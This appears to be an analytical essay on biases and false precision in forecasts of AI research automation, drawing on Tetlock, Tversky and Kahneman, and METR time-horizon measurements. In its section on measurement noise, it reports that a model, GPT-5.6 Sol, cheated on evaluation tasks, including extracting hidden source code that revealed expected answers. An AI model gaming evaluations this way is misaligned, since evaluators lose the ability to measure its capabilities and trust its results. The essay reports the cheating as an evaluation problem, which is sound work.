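Expertise doesn't seem to protect people. For his book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock asked some political experts to work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. *Mind Wide Open*, an essay about the book, reports that the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise, and that the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent afterwards. The outcomes excluded one another, so they could not all have become more likely, although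 some experts may have discovered a path they had overlooked and so had good reason to raise the probability of one outcome.

If an expert gave one outcome 40 per cent in a set that added up to 158, scaling the set back to 100 would reduce it to about 25 per cent. This assumes that the exercise inflated every outcome in the same proportion, but the most vivid ones may have been inflated most. CXO Advisory, an investment research site that also summarises the book, presents such excessive totals as a danger of open-mindedness, which it also credits for the best experts' accuracy.

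A story can seem more convincing when its signals agree. *Judgment under Uncertainty* reports that people predict a student's final grades more confidently from a first year of straight Bs than from a mixture of As and Cs. For the same reason, a scenario in which the numbers of papers, repositories and deployments rise together will feel well supported, even if the three counts largely provide the same information.

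### More detail, less probability

Detail also makes a scenario more convincing, though adding detail can never make it more probable. The probability that two things are both true cannot exceed the probability of either one, a principle that Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They argue that people's intuitive judgments do not follow this rule, because a combination can resemble what people expect more closely than one of its parts does. People make the conjunction error when they rank the combination as more probable than one of its parts.

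The table builds up the running scenario one detail at a time, with invented probabilities.

| Story so far | Chance of the new detail, given the rest | Chance of the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do most AI research by 2030 | – | 10% |
| A new training method made them reliable on long projects | 60% | 6% |
| An American company got there first | 80% | 4.8% |
| It kept the fact secret for six months | 40% | 1.9% |

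The last version explains how the change happened, who made it and why nobody noticed. Many readers would find it more believable than the bare statement in the first row, though it is less than a fifth as likely. Each detail is plausible, and two are more likely than not.

A reader can still learn something from a detail. Someone who had seen no way for agents to become reliable might hear about the training method and assign 12 per cent to the story in the second row. That is legitimate, but they must then assign at least 12 per cent to the first row too, because it includes every future in the second.

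Long chains of likely steps mislead people in a similar way. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which participants could bet on drawing a red marble once from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90 per cent red. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet had a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) and the single draw had a 50 per cent chance. Participants also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 per cent red, although that bet had a 52 per cent chance. Tversky and Kahneman attribute both results to anchoring, in which people start from the probability of one draw (90 or 10 per cent) and don't adjust it enough.

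Both mistakes can affect judgements about automated research. A scenario that needs seven steps, each 90 per cent likely given the previous ones, has less than an even chance. But if there were seven independent routes to automated research, each with a 10 per cent chance, it would be slightly more likely than not that at least one succeeded, and a critic who refuted them one at a time could easily miss this. Someone who anchors on the probability of a single step or route tends to overestimate the chance of a specific scenario and underestimate the chance that research is automated by any route.

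The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputes that the conjunction fallacy and several related findings are failures of reasoning, and writes of "so-called biases". People may interpret the shorter statement more narrowly than the experimenter does, for instance by taking "agents do most AI research" to mean that they do it without any new training method. A writer who publishes probabilities for clearly defined events can't use that defence, because the conjunction rule applies to those events however readers interpret them.

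### Question wording in surveys of AI researchers

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecast date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the one for machines outperforming humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues list this gap among framing effects, where rewording a question changes the answers. But they also say that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. If respondents understood the question that way, they had a reason to give a later date, and the wording accounts for only part of the gap. The same review reports that different framings of a single definition can move estimates by 10 to 15 years, which is a cleaner measure of framing because the definition stays the same.

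Unlike the wheel, the framing of a question can change answers without supplying a number. Different wordings may bring different pictures to mind, perhaps a computer solving problems in one case and an empty hospital ward or building site in the other. In both effects, the answer depends on something that has no bearing on when the technology will arrive. A scenario writer who quotes one median from such a survey is therefore also relying on the wording of the question that produced it.

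The answer options in a questionnaire can act as a numerical anchor. Klein and colleagues repeated an experiment that asked people how much television they watched each day. People whose options ended at "more than two and a half hours" were less likely to report watching that much than people whose options started there. The effect was about half a standard deviation. A survey that asked when research will be automated and offered only options up to 2040 could influence respondents in the same way.

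Sarma and colleagues describe a possible, more general anchor in AI forecasting called "moving horizon" bias, a tendency to predict human-level AI in 15 to 25 years no matter when the forecast is made. They caution that the finding comes from limited data, and most of the recent estimates they collect do not fit it. The 2023 survey's median date was 24 years away, but the previous year's was 38, and the median on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to about seven in early 2026.

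### Whether experts anchored on past progress

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. Anchoring on the past is an obvious possible cause. An expert who started from last year's score and adjusted it upwards too little would predict too low a score this year.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the other saw the same numbers in descending order. The median estimate was 512 for the ascending order and 2,250 for the descending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards too little, so both groups guessed far too low, and the group that began with small numbers guessed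 lower. Forecasters who judge compounding growth by eye could make the same mistake, although experts have more time and can use a spreadsheet.

Some evidence also suggests that experts adjust too little when events surprise them. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds with how far Bayes' theorem required them to, given their own earlier probabilities. "Foxes", his name for experts who draw on many ideas, moved about 59 per cent of the required distance. "Hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea, moved about 19 per cent, and in some exercises they moved the wrong way. If a surprise should have taken an expert from 10 to 50 per cent, a typical fox would have moved to about 34 per cent and a typical hedgehog to about 18 per cent.

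None of this shows that the AI experts were anchored. Forecasts can also be too low because of an unexpected advance in training methods. One such advance can raise scores on many benchmarks at once, so ten low forecasts might reflect a single mistake that the experts couldn't have avoided by using the available evidence better. Scores can also rise because test questions leaked into the training data, and an expert predicting real ability would have had no reason to account for that.

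An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could show all the experts the same past scores, then ask a randomly chosen half whether next year's score will be above 40 per cent and the other half whether it will be above 80 per cent. Everyone would then estimate the score. A large gap between the two halves' estimates would reveal anchoring, since both had the same information. If the halves agreed and were both too low, the experts must have shared some other error. Until somebody runs this experiment, the low forecasts are good evidence that experts err in one direction, but weak evidence about why.

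Writers who start from a fast scenario can make the opposite mistake. *AI 2027* predicted that scores on one set of programming problems would rise about five times as much by mid-2025 as they did. The overestimate might have come from anchoring on a story of rapid progress, or it might have been ordinary error.

A forecaster who revises a forecast may still be anchored to the old one. In late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030, which Sarma and colleagues welcome as a sign that he was updating on evidence instead of anchoring to his earlier position. Revising the date was better than refusing to move, but Tetlock's foxes also revised their views in the right direction and still stopped well short. The test is how far a forecaster moves relative to the strength of the evidence.

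### Scenarios that change the later signals

A forecast about technology, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what it predicts by influencing the people who build the technology. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. Optimistic forecasts can speed up development by attracting money and talent, while pessimistic ones can discourage investment.

Moore's law is their main example. It began as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals. The American semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies, investors and governments planned around it. Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace.

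Each new doubling therefore showed that engineers could still meet the target, which was informative because a roadmap can't make an impossible chip work. But it was poor evidence that the original trend would have continued if nobody had been aiming for it.

Published scenarios of advanced AI could affect their own evidence in the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that heavy investment in computing power is 80 per cent likely if automated research is coming by 2030 and 40 per cent likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2, and seeing the investment raises a starting probability of 10 per cent to 18 per cent. Then suppose that a widely read scenario persuades investors that automated research is near. Heavy investment might become 85 per cent likely if they are right and 70 per cent likely if they are wrong. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the same investment raises the probability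 only to 12 per cent. Someone who counted the investment as a successful prediction would partly be measuring the scenario's popularity.

A scenario can also undermine its own predictions, for instance by frightening a government into restricting automated research. Critics might then say the author misjudged the technology. Sarma and colleagues also warn that social ties and shared incentives between forecasters and AI companies can lead both groups to make the same errors.

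The effect of any one scenario on investors and officials is hard to measure, because they read many things and have their own reasons for acting. A writer can still give less weight to signals that enthusiasm alone could produce, such as spending plans, company announcements and new laws. Enthusiasm alone is less likely to produce success on a difficult independent test, because the agent has to be able to do the work, even if investment may help it pass sooner.

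### What reduces anchoring

Warning people about anchoring does not appear to be enough to prevent it. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues repeated earlier experiments in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* and found that a warning did not change the size of the effect. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, lists another attempt, from 2021, which found evidence that warnings do not help when people come up with the starting point themselves. Payment for accuracy did not help with the wheel either, so trying harder is unlikely to be a remedy. The more promising remedies change what people do before they settle on an answer.

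An analyst can write down a probability for the scenario, and the likelihood ratios of the possible results, before opening a new survey or benchmark report. The figure can't influence this first estimate, and comparing it with a second estimate made after reading the report shows how far the figure moved the analyst. The argument for this method rests more on logic than on trials. The first estimate may also become an anchor itself, and Tetlock's experts moved too little from theirs. Calculating the second estimate from the likelihood ratio, and explaining any departure from the result, would guard against anchoring on either the figure or the first estimate. The method works badly for famous numbers, because most forecasters have already seen them.

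**Starting from several base rates.** Someone judging the running scenario might ask how often technology companies meet their most ambitious public deadlines, and also how often machines have taken over most of a profession within four years. Suppose the answers were 25 and 2 per cent. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the first to 40 per cent and the second to about 4. The choice of starting point would then matter far more than the signal, and an analyst who used only one base rate could miss this. There is no special reason to trust the average of the two, and if both comparisons are poor, adding more will not improve them. This remedy also lacks direct experimental support, but it at least keeps the analyst from starting with one convenient number without noticing that there were others.

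**Writing rival scenarios from the same signals** has the best evidence. Hirt and Markman ran three experiments in which participants explained either one or two hypothetical outcomes before judging what was likely. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias, even when it was not the opposite of the first. Participants seemed to realise that the future was less predictable than they had thought, and went on to consider possibilities they had not been asked to explain. The third experiment found that the benefit depended on how plausible the alternative seemed, so a weak rival scenario written as a formality would probably achieve little.

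Tetlock's exercise seems to show the opposite, since his experts considered many scenarios and ended with worse probabilities. This may be because they rated each outcome separately and could raise every number, whereas someone who has to say which outcome is most likely cannot favour all of them. Rival scenarios are therefore safer when the writer makes their probabilities add up to 100 per cent, with a share set aside for futures that nobody has described. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) similarly propose that planners use scenarios and probabilistic forecasts together, though this has not been tested as a remedy.

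**Asking what the opposite signal would have changed.** Suppose a writer gave agents an even chance of passing a demanding research test, and raised the probability of the scenario from 10 to 15 per cent when they passed. A failure should then have lowered it to 5 per cent, because the estimates after the two possible results must average 10. A writer who would have dismissed a failure as a flaw in the test cannot justify adding 5 points for a pass.

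Hirt and Markman cite several experiments in which instructions to "consider the opposite" reduced the bias from explaining an outcome and overconfidence in general. Most of that work asked people to imagine the opposite outcome rather than the opposite evidence, so it supports this remedy only indirectly. But there is good reason to think the question is necessary, because Collins reports that few of Tetlock's experts spontaneously considered how likely an event would be if their own understanding of the world were wrong. Without that probability, nobody can work out a likelihood ratio. The best time to ask is before the result arrives, when the writer doesn't yet know which answer would be convenient.

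## False precision in dates and probabilities

False precision means stating a date, quantity or probability more exactly than the evidence and the model behind it support. A writer who predicts automated AI research in March 2027 sounds better informed than one who predicts it "within a few years", even if both have looked at the same few measurements.

Such a date can be less certain than it looks. The measurements may be noisy, several reasonable models may turn them into different dates, and the quantity measured may be only loosely connected to the scenario. METR's time horizons have all three problems, which METR has documented unusually openly. In a January post (METR, 2026), one of the original study's main authors complained that many people overstate the precision of the estimates.

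### Noise in the time horizon

METR gives an AI model about 230 tasks, several times each, and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the time each task takes a skilled human. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent success rate. To locate that point, METR needs many tasks that the model often fails, and it has been running out of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

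METR estimated that the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The ends of that interval are 2.7 doublings apart, which is about a year of progress if horizons double every 131 days. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its web page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the task suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

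The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. When METR (2026) released the suite in January, it had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In March METR (2026) compared estimates with measured times for tasks that had both, and concluded that about four in five estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Errors of this size tend to inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks that look longest are often those with overestimated lengths. Correcting for this might lower the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 per cent, though METR could not rule out a much smaller or larger correction.

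Cheating made the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol even less certain. In June 2026 METR (2026) found that this OpenAI model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
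|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest and lowest estimates are about 4.6 doublings apart, or 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust, but it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. This rough conclusion drew on several kinds of evidence and was more secure than any of the exact figures.

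Noise on this scale can also make a forecast impossible to score. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted what the longest time horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. But the interval for Mythos Preview contains all three of her numbers, so that measurement cannot show which was closest.

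In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title also mentions the growing difficulty of measurement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Longer tasks should raise the limit on what the tests can measure, but timing human experts on them is expensive.

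### Several models for the same data

METR's curve gives the probability that an AI model completes a task as:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses *h* and β to best fit the results, and the choice of curve has odd effects. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the new curve fell more steeply and reached 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

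METR tried several other reasonable curves, and the estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done very well on five research-engineering problems. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. Most of METR's variations lowered the 50 per cent horizon, but nearly all stayed within the original interval, so the interval is a better summary than the 12-hour estimate.

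A date also requires a growth rate. Suppose someone wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, roughly a working month. Going from 12 to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, because 2 to the power of 3.8 is about 14. METR's January release gives several doubling times, depending on which models and tasks the analyst includes. Counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, they lead to these dates:

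| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Date reached | Doubling time, current tasks | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 109 days | March 2027 | 89 days | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | October 2027 | 131 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | 196 days | February 2028 |

With the current tasks, the choice of starting year alone moves the date by 13 months. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, which corresponds to March to October 2027. That range excludes the dates from both other periods, because an interval calculated within one model doesn't include the uncertainty about whether that model is right.

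The data since 2024 are the better guide if a new way of training models permanently changed the pace, but they cover few models, and part of the rapid growth could be a one-off gain. The longer record smooths out such episodes but mixes very different kinds of system. People who repeat a doubling time often leave out the period it covers. Newsroom America says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and said only that growth might have sped up in 2024.

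The date also depends on the starting value. At 131 days per doubling, starting from 5.3 hours instead of 12 would move it from June to November 2027, and starting from 66 hours would move it to July 2026. Requiring 80 per cent success would shift it further, to around September 2028 at the same rate, because the 80 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 was only about 70 minutes, more than seven doublings short of a working month. Someone who gave only "June 2027" would have made all these choices without telling the reader.

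The calculation also combines doubling times from January 2026, before METR corrected a statistical mistake, with the 12-hour figure from March, after the correction. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and earlier models' by less, so recalculated doubling times would probably be somewhat longer. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed 167 hours in June 2026.

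METR's assessment of AI progress at Anthropic has similar problems. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI), Rodriguez explains that Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. A twofold speed-up is well inside the range that METR's figures imply for AI's contribution, so they cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The article's heading nonetheless states, without qualification, that AI is building AI "twice as fast".

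In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user drew other trend lines through the same public chart. One seemed to fit quite well. It had a sudden jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, compared with METR's headline figure of 1.9. The difference matters for forecasting because a past jump does not make later progress faster.

### Errors grow with distance

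Even an accurate measurement and a good model leave an error that grows as a forecast looks further ahead. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how fast it grows, using the cost histories of 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a steady trend with a random shock at every step, and tested their predictions by forecasting from past dates for which they knew the outcome. In the simplest version, the variance of the error (its average square) is proportional to:

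τ + τ² ÷ *m*

Here τ is the number of steps ahead, and *m* is the number of past steps used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the τ future shocks, whose variances add up. The second term comes from error in the estimated trend. That error repeats at every step, so after τ steps it is τ times as large and its square is τ² times as large. A longer history reduces this term because past shocks average out.

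A forecast five steps ahead has a relative variance of 5 + 25/5 = 10 with five steps of history, and 5 + 25/20 = 6.25 with 20 steps. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so quadrupling the history reduces it by only 21 per cent. For a forecast 20 steps ahead, the variances are 100 and 40, and the longer history reduces the typical error by 37 per cent.

If a step is a year, the METR data since 2023 provide about three steps, and a forecast for 2030 is about four steps ahead. The relative variance is then 4 + 16/3, or 9.3, and more than half of it comes from uncertainty about the growth rate. Using the data since 2019 would lower it to about 6.3. But the formula assumes that the underlying rate never changed, which forecasters disagree about, so the lower figure may not justify using the longer record. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in neighbouring years tend to be related,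 which makes real errors larger than the formula suggests. The formula also leaves out measurement error, so its result for time horizons is closer to a minimum.

### From long tasks to automated research

The dates for a working month are dates for a result on METR's software tasks, not for the running scenario. A measured horizon of exactly 167 hours would mean that the model was expected to complete half of the tasks in METR's suite that take a skilled human that long. METR stresses that its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and that its human experts, like new employees, had little background knowledge of them. Research projects often lack a clear measure of success, and a researcher may have worked on related problems for years.

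Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark gives almost no information about whether AI will transform society. He points out that its tasks seldom require an agent to deal with other people, use scarce resources carefully or avoid costly mistakes. That is a strong argument against using the graph to predict when AI research will be automated. But AI research includes a lot of programming with clear tests, so longer horizons must give some information about how much of that research agents can take over.

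METR's November 2026 update provides more direct evidence about research skills that programming tasks don't test. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could therefore reach a month-long horizon on checkable tasks while people still had to decide what was worth investigating.

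Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies suggests that benchmarks can greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. If, for illustration, horizons on real research were one-sixteenth as long as on benchmarks, AI would need four more doublings to reach a given milestone, a delay of about 17 months at 131 days per doubling. The delay would keep growing if the horizon on real work also doubled more slowly, as Naam's data suggest. More tasks and human timings would narrow METR's intervals, but they would not show how to convert benchmark horizons into horizons on real research.

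### Whether to attach probabilities at all

A writer who recognises these uncertainties might give a probability instead of a date, but a probability can also be too precise. Some critics think nobody should give probabilities for questions like this.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways of estimating a probability. An insurer counts past cases, but there are no past cases of human extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics, but no comparable theory of AI exists. The third is personal judgement, but forecasters can't build a track record on events that are rare or have never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published numbers are guesses that look like measurements. They add that a government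 that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, so it can't justify the restriction with a forecaster's intuition.

Their argument applies less strongly to the running scenario, which somebody could define now and check in 2030. But that scenario has no good comparison group or established theory either, so for now its probability depends on judgement too.

Climate researchers had a similar dispute in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions without saying how likely any of them was. Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that policymakers need to know how likely the dangerous outcomes are, and that if experts didn't estimate the probabilities, people who knew less would. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying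 dangers in an uncertain climate* that emissions depend on choices societies have yet to make, so nobody can treat them as natural scientists treat repeated events. They feared that probabilities would hide real uncertainty behind a spurious expert opinion.

Later events support part of Schneider's prediction. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that researchers and journalists had often presented a later high-emissions scenario as the expected outcome of doing nothing, though its developers had not intended it that way. Readers had assumed probabilities even though none were given. But this doesn't show that probabilities assigned in 2001 would have been any good.

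Using words instead of numbers is also risky, because people can interpret the same phrase differently. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, as saying there is "a reasonable chance" of a catastrophic AI disaster within six months. One reader might take this to mean 10 per cent and another 50. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence official Sherman Kent recalled asking colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility" in a 1951 report. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, a disagreement that numbers would have exposed.

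### What rounding loses

The best evidence for stating exact probabilities comes from *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), by Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues. They took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them to a few broad categories, like the verbal ones intelligence analysts use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the most skilled forecasters. The loss did not come only from extreme probabilities or from questions about to be settled.

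A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, shows where the loss comes from. For a yes-or-no question it is:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. If the true probability is *q*, stating *r* instead raises the average score by (*r* − *q*)². Rounding a correct 13 per cent to 10 therefore raises it by 0.03², or 0.0009 per question, which is tiny compared with the effect of chance on any one question's score. A forecaster would need about 2,000 independent questions, all with a true probability of 13 per cent, for the average difference to reach twice its standard error, a common test of whether a difference is more than chance.

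Tournament forecasters could show that their extra digits contained information because they answered many questions and received scores. Nobody has 2,000 outcomes against which to score forecasts about the automation of AI research. The tournament questions also closed within about a year, and forecasters learned from the results. Friedman and colleagues found that precision helped even on the longer questions in their data, but those covered much less time than a forecast for 2030, let alone one for 2100.

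Rounding does more harm when the original judgement was more accurate. Rounding to the nearest 10 percentage points typically moves a probability by about 3 points. That is a serious loss for a forecaster who is usually off by 2 points, but if the forecaster is usually off by 15, it raises the average squared error by only about 4 per cent. Judgements about the running scenario are probably closer to the second case, since small changes in assumptions move them by many points. The finding therefore gives little support for reporting a probability of 13 per cent instead of "roughly 10 to 15".

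Rounding while working would still be a mistake. In an earlier calculation, one warning flag raised the running scenario's probability from 10 to 13 per cent. Three independent signals of that strength would raise it to about 22 per cent. An analyst who rounded to the nearest 10 after every signal would return to 10 each time and miss the accumulated evidence. Rounding in percentage points also works badly near zero, where 0.1 per cent and 4 per cent both round to zero although the second is 40 times the first.

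The tournament evidence applies much better to near-term questions with clear answers. Forecasters could give an exact probability that an independent evaluator will report, by the end of 2027, that agents lead more than half of the research at a large laboratory. A few dozen such questions could expose a badly overconfident forecaster, though they would not show whether someone can tell a 13 per cent chance from a 10 per cent one.

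### Ranges, sets of probabilities and unweighted scenarios

Suppose an analyst has seen the warning flag for papers on agents and has to report how likely the running scenario now is. The honest answer is imprecise, and there are several ways to write it down. (The starting probabilities that follow are invented.)

The simplest way to avoid false precision is to give a range. If 5 to 20 per cent seemed defensible before the flag, and the flag's likelihood ratio is between 1.1 and 1.36, the new range is 5.5 to 25 per cent. Readers can see that the flag moved the estimate by much less than the analyst's uncertainty about where to start. But the analyst must explain what the limits mean, because readers may take them for a statistical confidence interval or simply use the midpoint. Ranges can also be informal. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 under 50 per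 cent, "but not so far under", which tells readers that he is neither confident of it nor dismissive, without making up an exact figure.

A set of probabilities keeps the reasoning behind each number. Philosophers and statisticians have developed this idea into a field called imprecise probability. They imagine a committee in which each member has a complete and consistent view and updates it separately, rather than one analyst with one belief.

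| View | Before the flag | Likelihood ratio | After the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming is the main obstacle to automated research | 20% | 1.36 | 25% |
| Judgement about what to investigate is the main obstacle | 5% | 1.10 | 5.5% |
| Laboratories close to automation would publish less | 10% | 0.90 | 9% |

The range for this committee would also be 5.5 to 25 per cent, but it would not show that one member became less confident. The set shows the disagreement and which question would be worth investigating next.

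It can also support a decision without anyone choosing a single probability. Suppose a university could spend $1 million redesigning its courses so that students learn to check agents' work, and that this would save it $25 million if the scenario came true. The change is worthwhile at any probability above 4 per cent, so all three views support it. A $4 million programme with the same benefit would be worthwhile only above 16 per cent, so only the first view supports it. The university would have to decide which view it believed, or look for a cheaper programme.

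Deciding which starting probabilities are reasonable enough to include in a set is as much a judgement as choosing a single probability. The set can't include every probability from 0 to 100 per cent, because its range would still be 0 to 100 after any ordinary signal and the analyst could never learn anything.

An unweighted scenario has no probability attached. The analyst could describe one future in which agents do most of the research and three others in which people direct the agents, the agents remain unreliable, or the law restricts them. These scenarios work well for testing a plan, because the university can ask how its courses would fare in each. But they convey weak evidence badly. The flag, for example, left all four futures possible, so the set looks the same before and after it. Readers may also assume that each scenario has a 25 per cent chance. If the analyst then splits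 the first into two endings, its apparent share rises to 40 per cent, although nothing in the world has changed. The analyst could prevent some of these problems without giving a number by saying which scenario seems least likely, or which has become more likely since the last edition.

The direction in which a forecast changes can be more reliable than the date or probability it gives. Between the last two surveys of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. The median date for machines outperforming humans at every task also moved earlier, but by much less. Sarma and colleagues consider the direction of the change robust, but the exact dates highly sensitive to definitions and methods.

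These forms suit different uses, and an analyst can combine them. Unweighted scenarios help planners find weaknesses in a plan, and a set of probabilities shows whether a decision depends on a disputed assumption. A short public statement about the running scenario could give a range, such as "roughly 5 to 25 per cent, slightly higher than before the new data". Dates for the extrapolated horizon also need a range. An analyst who combined the extreme starting values for Opus 4.6 with the fastest and slowest current doubling times would get dates from June 2026 to October 2028. "Probably in 2027 or 2028, if the trend continues and the measure remains usable" is about as exact as the data allow, though it is less quotable than "January 2027".
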